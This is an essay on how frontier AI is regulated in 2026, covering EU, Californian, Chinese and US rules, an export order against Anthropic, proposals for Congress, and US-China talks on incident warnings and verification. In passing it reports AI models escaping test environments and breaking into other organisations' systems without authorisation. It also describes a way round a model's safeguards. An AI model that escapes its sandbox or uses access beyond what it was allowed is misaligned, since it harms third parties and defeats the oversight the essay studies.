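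Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to carry "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that figure or learning that it will. The notice should usually arrive early, because a company that has reserved 100,000 chips knows from the start how large its run will be, and the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 ask developers to estimate the total before pre-training begins. If a developer using 100,000 H100s instead waited until it had passed 10^25 FLOP and then took the full two weeks, it would send its notice on day 17, with nearly 6 × 10^25 FLOP already done. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it does not have to wait for an answer before it trains.

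The Act then requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Most leading developers follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Those who sign its safety chapter send the EU AI Office a safety framework and, normally before release, a report on each model. They must also bring in outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. A company that has not signed must show in some other adequate way that it complies. No EU body has to approve the report before the developer releases the model.

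Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and test models itself. If its tests raise serious concern, it can order the developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but officials have to build the case for doing so. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million, which gives it far more reason to fear EU enforcement than California's.

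California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. A large developer must publish its safety framework and follow it, report on each new model at release, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law gives officials no power to refuse permission. New York came closer to a binding standard. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. Illinois also requires an outside check of the company every year, which puts its law a step higher on the scale from notification to authorisation.

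China's rules are the strictest in practice, although they look the mildest on paper. A company that offers a chatbot to the public must assess its security and file the result with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The service cannot open until officials accept the filing, so acceptance amounts to a licence to release. The assessment is mostly about content. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, on topics such as subversion and discrimination, and acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of those sampled. A model could pass easily and still be able to help with a cyberattack. The 2023 measures also exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese company can train a model of any size and use it internally without filing. That may change, as China's economic planning agency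 said in November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

### Does the EU Act cover a model still in testing?

The EU has broad powers over a model once it is on sale, but lawyers disagree about whether those powers apply to a model still in the laboratory. The question became urgent in 2026, when Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed testing incidents of their own (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Some lawyers think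 the Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026).

There is a good textual argument that the EU AI Act does not cover an unreleased model in a test environment, because such a model seems to fit two exclusions. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

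Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. A company whose model escaped by accident and broke into a stranger's server was not running such a trial, even though the model affected the real world.

The better argument for the Commission comes from the Act's duties. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. The duty to notify can also arise before a model is finished, which would be odd if the Act did not apply until release. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main pre-training run. On this reading, a developer that later sells the model has to answer for how it handled the risks during development.

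The two readings can be partly reconciled. If a company never releases the model, the exemption probably protects the company under this Act. If it does release the model, the Commission can ask what it learned from the escape and what it changed. In either case, Article 2(8) leaves the rest of EU law in force, including the law against breaking into computers. This result is awkward for anyone who wants training permits, because the EU has the strongest of these laws, but its authority is most doubtful before release, when a permit would have to operate.

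### The export order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department informed Anthropic by letter that it would need a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

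The government did not publish its reasons. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials had described a way round Fable's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. The company said that the flaws it found this way were minor, that other public models could find them too, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases across the industry. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, cites public reports that another American company had warned about the models' ability to find unknown security holes and write working attacks.

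The letter was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has regularly sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. No previous letter had covered every foreign national in the world.

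Commerce gave two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also let it require a licence where an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the worry about foreign intelligence services had some basis in fact, given what the models could reportedly do. But the letter applied equally to people in countries that rule doesn't cover, such as Canada.

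A more basic doubt is whether using a model amounts to exporting it, since users get answers without receiving the weights or the source code. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the regulations treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner as an export, but the Commerce Department has said that merely potential access is not a release. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it also said that using software over the internet is not an export. Commerce could reply that access lets foreign laboratories copy a model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard essay finds this unconvincing because people can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the rules do not treat handing over the program as a release of its source code. Congress has been considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests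 that many legislators think it lacks that power now.

The procedure was also thin. A congressional letter published by Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked, among other things, who would decide whether to restore access and whether other developers had received similar letters. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that none had needed to. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June. Three days later Commerce let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the order altogether, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). The order lasted 18 days, so the courts may never rule on whether it was lawful.

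The episode is discouraging for shared assessments. Before the launch, the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic puts the total testing at thousands of hours. None of it had legal weight when the Commerce Department changed its mind. Allied governments had no part in the decision either, although losing the models hurt their cyber defences, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A foreign regulator that had accepted the American test results would still have had a sound assessment, but nobody could have used the model.

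### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

OpenAI, by contrast, received a request. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6 but offered it only to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states that the company did this at the government's request and had "shared" the partners' participation with officials. Press accounts describe a stronger government role. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, wrote that the government had to clear customers first, and TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) relayed a report that it would approve them case by case. OpenAI cited no legal order, and it objected to such a process becoming the long-term default. But the White House's request came two weeks after the Anthropic letter and must have been hard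 to refuse.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the American advocacy group ARI, calls the two actions together a de facto licensing scheme. That fairly describes their effect, but a licensing office publishes its criteria and must treat applicants equally. Here, one company got a binding letter and its main rival got a phase-in.

Strangely, President Trump had disclaimed licensing only ten days before the letter to Anthropic. On 2 June he signed the order White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a voluntary procedure. It has three parts:

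- The government develops a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which ones count as "covered frontier models".
- A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- The two then choose together which partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model early.

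Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Section 3(c) adds that nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. This only stops officials from reading a licensing power into the order. It leaves their powers under other laws in place, and Commerce relied on one of those powers.

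The arrangement is voluntary, but its secrecy is a bigger obstacle to mutual recognition. The test and its threshold are classified. In August the White House also decided not to publish the framework, so only the companies that might take part would know its terms (Forlini, 2026). According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the framework would probably set rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and insider risks. A foreign government cannot sensibly accept a pass mark it is not allowed to see, although there are good reasons to hide the questions in a cyber test. The test also leaves out biological weapons and loss of control.

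The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, signed by President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. On the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). That order did not change developers' duties. Mascellino describes four layers of control in the accord. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator checks both, and independent directors oversee the whole arrangement.

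This is one of the few American documents that cover both training and release. But it gives the government no role and sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

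### Two blueprints for Congress

OpenAI and Anthropic have each told Congress what such a law should contain, and they disagree about whether the government should be able to refuse permission.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) came out on 2 June, the day of the first executive order. It proposes that CAISI, the American testing centre, evaluate the most capable models before release, and that this become compulsory once the centre has enough staff. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide, then publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. This puts the proposal at the level of assessment and audit. Certified outside assessors would also periodically examine powerful models in internal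 use and progress towards AI that improves itself, so oversight would not be limited to models awaiting release.

The deadline rule gives legislators who dislike regulation a reason to cut CAISI's budget. If the centre can examine four models a year and companies release ten, six go out unexamined, and a smaller budget would increase that number. OpenAI proposes building up the centre before making evaluation compulsory, which works only as long as Congress keeps funding it.

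Anthropic's plan, published the same month, borrows from aircraft regulation. It would let the government block a release but not a training run. A qualified third party would test each large model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a public agency or a private body that the government licenses and inspects. The plan also calls for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic objected to the Commerce order partly because it did not come from a transparent and fair process set out in law.

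By November, Amodei had moved closer to authorisation for training. His new essay proposes five elements for a law: risk assessment, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a controlled pace for the whole frontier. The government could block risky training as well as release. After a company built a much stronger model, it would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. A developer would still not need a permit for each run. Training would go ahead unless officials stepped in, as in the treaty Scholefield and colleagues proposed.

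| | OpenAI, June | Anthropic, June | Amodei, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory outside testing | Yes, once CAISI is ready | Yes | Yes |
| Power to block release | No | Yes | Yes |
| Power to block training | No | No | Yes, if risky |

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December 2026. The charge is that large companies ask for rules they can afford and smaller rivals cannot. This is a serious objection to any fixed cost. Suppose a full set of tests and audits costs $5 million. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed costs about $139 million, so compliance adds less than 4 per cent. The same tests and audits would double the costs of a start-up that spent $5 million on a model. Compute and revenue thresholds exempt the start-up for now, but a capability threshold would not,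 and neither would a compute threshold that falls each year as methods improve.

The objection is weaker against the waiting period, which would apply first to the companies with the strongest models. Waiting would give their competitors 60 to 90 days to catch up, unless those competitors were under the same rule. Discretion is the greater danger, because an official who can block a training run on vague grounds can also favour a well-connected company or punish one that has fallen out with the government. Just Security noted speculation of this kind after the June order, prompted by the Department of War's decision in February to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

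Companies can also capture a regulator by keeping it weak. ARI complains that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own safety commitments or worked around them in the past two years, and that no existing law requires those commitments to be adequate. It wants the government to set the standards and to have a fair, defined procedure for pausing a model that breaks them. It would let federal law replace state law only where the federal rules met these conditions. OpenAI's framework would have Congress override state laws on frontier safety without creating a power to block models. If Congress adopted the override and then underfunded CAISI, the country would have less oversight than it has now.

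### Clauses that accept someone else's work

Very few provisions in these laws let a developer satisfy one authority by satisfying another.

The EU Act provides for recognising foreign assessment bodies, but this would not cover assessments of frontier models. Under Article 39, a body in a foreign country can do the work of a European notified body if that country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the same requirements or equivalent ones. A recital urges the Commission to seek such agreements, and the EU and the United States tried the same arrangement in 1998. However, notified bodies certify certain "high-risk" systems, such as some that identify people by their faces. They have no role for general-purpose models, including frontier models, which the AI Office supervises itself.

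Two other provisions could give foreign assessments an indirect role. The Commission may appoint independent experts to test a general-purpose model on its behalf, and it could choose people who had already tested that model elsewhere. Developers can also show compliance by following European standards once these exist. Because European standards bodies often adopt international standards, a shared test method could become part of EU law that way. Two countries would then have the same method, though each would still judge the results for itself.

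California's law has the clearest recognition clause. The state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose rules on incident reporting are at least as strict as California's. If a developer then declares that it will follow the federal rule, California treats the developer as complying with the state's rule. A developer that breaks the federal rule also breaks California's. This is a finding of equivalence, and it is well designed because the state keeps its power to punish. But the clause covers only incident reports, and only federal rules can qualify, so a report to EU authorities does not count. Congress has not yet passed a reporting law for frontier AI that California could designate.

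OpenAI's blueprint would go somewhat further. It proposes common standards so that one yearly audit could serve several jurisdictions. It would also ban federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a "recognized safety evaluation". OpenAI does not specify who would decide which evaluations are recognised. If those from the British institute or the EU AI Office were included, government purchasing would give them some legal effect in the United States for the first time, without a treaty.

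| Provision | What it accepts | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 39 | Foreign assessment bodies | High-risk systems only, and only with an agreement |
| EU AI Act, standards | Compliance with European standards | Foreign standards count only once Europe adopts them |
| California, SB 53 | Compliance with a designated federal rule | Incident reports only |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Audits to a common standard | A proposal |

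### One model in Brussels, Sacramento and Springfield

Suppose a Californian company called Alder trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and releases it in 2028 in the EU, California and Illinois. Alder earns several billion dollars a year, so all three laws apply in full.

Alder notifies the Commission when it commits the chips. It notifies neither state, because neither requires it. While the model is in training, Alder's staff and an outside laboratory test whether the model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks and whether it tries to escape control. Alder can reuse all of this evidence. It can put the same results in its confidential report to the AI Office and, with the sensitive parts removed, in the public report that California requires. It can also give the full logs to the auditor in Illinois.

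The Code of Practice also covers harmful manipulation, meaning a model that strategically distorts people's beliefs or behaviour, but California's definition of catastrophic risk does not. That definition covers weapons, serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and escape from control. It applies only where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Alder therefore has to run extra tests for the EU. It also has to write a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training data and appoint a representative in the EU, none of which concerns catastrophic risk.

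The outside laboratory's report cannot simply serve as the Illinois audit, because the laboratory examined a model, while the auditor must examine the company and do so every year, even if Alder releases nothing new. A single firm might do both jobs. A common audit standard would help most here, because much of an auditor's work is checking whether the company followed its own framework. Alder could write one framework strict enough for all three places, but it would then have to meet the strictest commitment everywhere, even where local law requires less.

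Incident reports are harder to combine, because Alder's lawyers have to check separately in each place whether anything reportable has happened. If thieves copy the model's weights and nobody is hurt, Alder has five days under the Code to tell the AI Office. In California the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so Alder may have nothing to report there. If the thieves later use the model to injure someone, Alder has 15 days to report it in California, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life.

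Alder can thus reuse most of the expensive technical work, and repeats mainly the paperwork, the manipulation tests and part of the audit. For this it needs only the right to send the same file to several offices, not a mutual recognition agreement. Neither the AI Office nor the two states issue approvals, so there are none to recognise. Mutual recognition will become an issue if Congress creates a power to block releases. The EU would then have to decide how far to rely on an American clearance, and the US government might expect European officials not to withdraw a model that American officials had cleared.

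Until then, letting the offices share information with each other would be more useful. Article 78 of the EU Act already allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement. California's law lets officials pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but does not mention foreign regulators.

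## Negotiations between governments, 2025 and 2026

Regulators in two countries can exchange files under their own laws, but limiting what developers in both countries train would require an agreement between their governments. Since early 2025, governments have agreed to keep talking about AI risk and, in a few cases, to warn each other of serious incidents. None has accepted a limit on training that another country could enforce.

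### Appeals and new forums in 2025

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU said they would work on common thresholds for severe AI risks. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced a general declaration without thresholds. About 60 countries signed it, including China, but the United States and Britain refused.

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, based in Shanghai, to help countries coordinate their AI rules and give poorer ones better access to the technology. President Xi Jinping promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn. The proposal did not include approving training runs or inspecting data centres, so a country could join without restricting any developer. It probably appeals most to governments that have no frontier companies and little say in other forums.

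The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. A scientific panel of 40 experts summarises research once a year, and its reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. A Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI and cannot bind states. In February 2026, 117 countries voted to appoint the panel's members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already told the Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

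Two public appeals in autumn 2025 asked for much more. In September more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, urged governments to agree on enforceable red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Their examples of what to prohibit included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and building systems that copy themselves without permission. In October the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported developing it. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement.

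Neither appeal is binding, and governments have less than a month left to meet the deadline in the first. Red lines would be harder to police than a compute threshold, because someone has to test for the forbidden behaviour, and testers can disagree, as the two Shanghai laboratories did about self-copying.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's third step

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Nobody can yet verify a slowdown, but governments could start work on these tools without trusting each other.

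Amodei adopted the phrase for his September plan. He thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from models that weak. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could now greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment. He is worried by the July attack by OpenAI's models, and also that AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take long enough to make each one safe, and that outside evaluators would confirm they had.

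The plan's first two steps, evaluators inside companies and coordination among democracies, involve countries already on fairly good terms. In the third step, the United States and other democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. Amodei says the steps need not come strictly in order and that some may be much harder than others.

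The third step looks much the hardest, partly because the method for verifying the first, embedded evaluators, would not carry over. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors answer to the bank's own government. It is difficult to imagine the US government giving Chinese evaluators an employee's access at Anthropic, or China's giving American evaluators the same access at DeepSeek. An agreement between the two would have to rely on the chip counts, network taps and re-run calculations described earlier, which are not ready.

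Critics also object to a leading company setting the terms. In the American debate, David Sacks calls this regulatory capture. A different and probably stronger objection abroad is that the terms would preserve the American lead. Amodei says coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the companies' commercial advantage or that lead, which may reassure Congress but gives China a reason to refuse. If the lead is eight months, as IFP estimates, and both countries halve their pace, the gap in capability will stay the same size, but Chinese developers will need 16 months instead of eight to reach today's American level.

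A proposal can be sound even if its author profits from it, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all backed the September call. But their support does not answer the Chinese objection, because they run Anthropic's main Western competitors. China would presumably want governments to negotiate the pace of a shared slowdown, and would want something in return, such as easier access to chips.

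### The summits of May and September

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin new talks on AI safety. The two countries had held only one earlier round, in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials supported the new talks because Washington might learn how far China had advanced and where it was vulnerable. Because this reasoning is public, Chinese officials may be careful about what they say.

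China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September, during their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and focused on a way for the two countries to communicate about incidents. Including AI in the trade talks was practical because those meetings were already happening. But trade negotiators do not test models, and a tariff dispute could easily interrupt the work on safety.

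Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. At the White House he said that the two countries should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other, work together to prevent the misuse of AI, and keep the technology under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua's account of the talks, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026). Each government published its own list of results, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both.

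| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A channel between the two governments | The same |
| Limit on training | None | None |

The White House reported that the United States and China had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Chinese officials evidently did not feel bound by this, since Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), the Chinese list of eight results, uses the ordinary word for artificial intelligence throughout. The difference is harmless in a press release, but in a treaty it could leave the two countries with different ideas of which systems they had agreed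 to limit.

These lists record political commitments. Neither contains a penalty or a procedure for disputes, and either government can withdraw at any time. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the summit had brought no specific new developments on AI. Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI unchanged. The two militaries did agree to sign a memorandum on crisis communication. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw this and the other working-level contacts as an effort to make stability outlast the two leaders' friendship.

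Three days after the visit, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China wants the UN to play the central role in governing AI and is also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). A UN process would give China many allies among developing countries, while the United States has more influence in direct talks because it controls the supply of advanced chips. This preference for the UN does not show whether China would accept inspections.

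### What would count as an incident?

The incident channel is the most useful result of the September summit, but Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using it and what each side would have to tell the other. As of mid-November, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

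Governments have written such rules quickly before. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until Swedish instruments had picked up the radiation. Five months later, countries adopted a convention on early notification. If an accident releases radioactive material that could affect other countries' safety, the convention requires the government to tell them immediately the time, place and nature of the accident.

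An AI version would need a trigger that officials can apply within an hour or so. "A model has gained unauthorised access to computers in the other country" is fairly clear, but "a model has shown dangerous behaviour" is unclear and would cover many ordinary test results. The July incident would have met the first definition only if one of the outside services had computers in China. The agreement would also have to cover stolen weights, because thieves could use them anywhere, although a government may be reluctant to admit that its leading company has lost them.

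A government cannot tell others about an incident until it learns of it, and the New York and California laws give developers days to report most incidents. An escaped model could do a great deal of harm in that time, so a channel between governments needs a much faster channel between companies and their own government. It also depends on both governments answering calls. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Technical officials might be less likely than ministers to refuse a call as a political gesture.

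### November: a call in Paris and a meeting in Shenzhen

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The call is voluntary and has no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A signatory that decided not to test a model could say that testing was not appropriate. The promise of alerts is firmer, and could help the smaller countries in the group, which have few other ways to learn about an incident at an American company.

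That month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay does not commit the government to anything, but it weakens a common argument against negotiating, that Chinese leaders do not take these dangers seriously and would use any talks only to slow America down.

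In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that he made no commitment to slow development. The exchange on testing would be new, since the September texts mention only risks and benefits. It would also be a first step towards comparable safety assessments, although the most important American test is classified.

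It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. In October a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman would not give a date or say whether senior officials would attend, and referred a reporter to the department in charge (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). On 17 November, EconoTimes described the talks as still due. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, and Xinhua's report by Yang and Wang (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, does not mention a round of the dialogue or any result from one. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so American officials may count the leaders' conversation as part of it.

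That conversation lasted about an hour and also covered trade, Iran and Taiwan (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. According to the Chinese account, Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. Trump said afterwards that the two had favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*). Bloomberg reported that he told foreign leaders the same day that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Voluntary guardrails would be consistent with both statements, unlike a requirement to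 get permission before training.

The most specific commitment from Shenzhen concerns weapons. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This resembles one of the red lines from the 2025 appeal and extends what Biden and Xi said in 2024 about decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account has only the general phrase about human control, and neither side has explained how the arrangement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The commitment would not restrict training, because a country could train a model of any size for its armed forces and still comply by having an officer approve each attack.

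Three days before the meeting, however, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The Chinese government could easily see a limit on training as part of the same policy.

On 23 November António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The secretary-general can propose such a framework but cannot require anyone to negotiate. A year is long enough to agree on a duty to report incidents, judging by the convention that followed Chernobyl, but too short to agree on an inspectorate. Diplomats spent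 more than a decade on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and AI inspections would not be worth having without the agreement of the United States, which had rejected robust regulation four days before Guterres's call.

### Steps short of a licence

MIRI's staged plan and several other proposals include smaller steps to be taken before any limit on training. Governments have accepted the steps that involve talks, but not those that would let one country check another.

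| Step | Who has accepted it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Talks on AI risks | United States and China | A public record of results |
| Warnings of incidents | United States and China, and separately the Paris Call's signatories | A definition of an incident and a deadline |
| Exchange of testing methods | Announced by the United States | Matching words in the published Chinese texts |
| Notice of large training runs to other governments | No government | A size limit and a list of what to report |
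| Common risk guidelines | No government, although 27 countries and the EU promised in 2024 to work on thresholds | Agreed capabilities and limits |
| Joint verification trials | No government | A site, money and permission |

Advance notice of training runs has a good precedent. Under an agreement in force since 1988, the United States and Russia (originally the Soviet Union) must notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, giving the planned date, launch area and expected landing area. The agreement reduces the chance that one side mistakes a test for an attack, without restricting launches.

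For a training run, the notice could state the site, the start date, the number of chips and the expected length. Suppose China announces a 60-day run on 50,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the run would use about 10^26 FLOP, and the chips should draw roughly 50 megawatts. If American satellites see cooling equipment for 100 megawatts, officials will know that the notice covers only about half of the site's capacity, and can ask about the rest.

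Such notices could build the confidence that the assurance game requires, which in the earlier example was a chance above two thirds that the rival would wait. Suppose state A begins with an even chance that B would honour a pause. A believes that an honest B's notices would match its satellite evidence 95 per cent of the time, and that a cheating B could manage this 40 per cent of the time. After one notice that matches, A should revise its estimate to:

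(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40) ≈ 0.70

One accurate notice would therefore be just enough in this invented case. But B can report honestly while the stakes are low and cheat later, so a long record of accurate notices is weaker evidence than the calculation suggests. Companies would also object to telling a rival's government when their next model is coming. The European Commission, which already receives such notices, has no duty to pass them to other governments.

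Common risk guidelines would list the capabilities that both countries consider dangerous and the precautions developers should take at each level. Chinese and American proposals already overlap to some extent. A framework written under China's cybersecurity standards committee in September 2025 covers loss of control and the misuse of AI to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's plan for Congress lists similar dangers, but the official American framework covers only cyberattacks. Biological weapons might be easier to agree on, because neither government gains much from a model that can help amateurs make them.

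Governments could begin joint trials before they agree on a limit, and the history of nuclear testing shows why such trials are useful. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty against underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. The US Senate did not approve it for 16 years, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In August and September 1988, each side used its own instruments to measure an explosion at the other's test site. The two governments then agreed on better verification rules, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990.

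In an AI trial, engineers from both countries could put monitoring equipment on the same small cluster and take turns trying to hide a training run from each other. They could use a harmless model, so neither side would risk its secrets. They would learn how often the equipment misses violations and raises false alarms. Export controls need not prevent this. Amodo is preparing its pilot on Nvidia H200s, which Bessent says are the most advanced chips that China can buy under licence.
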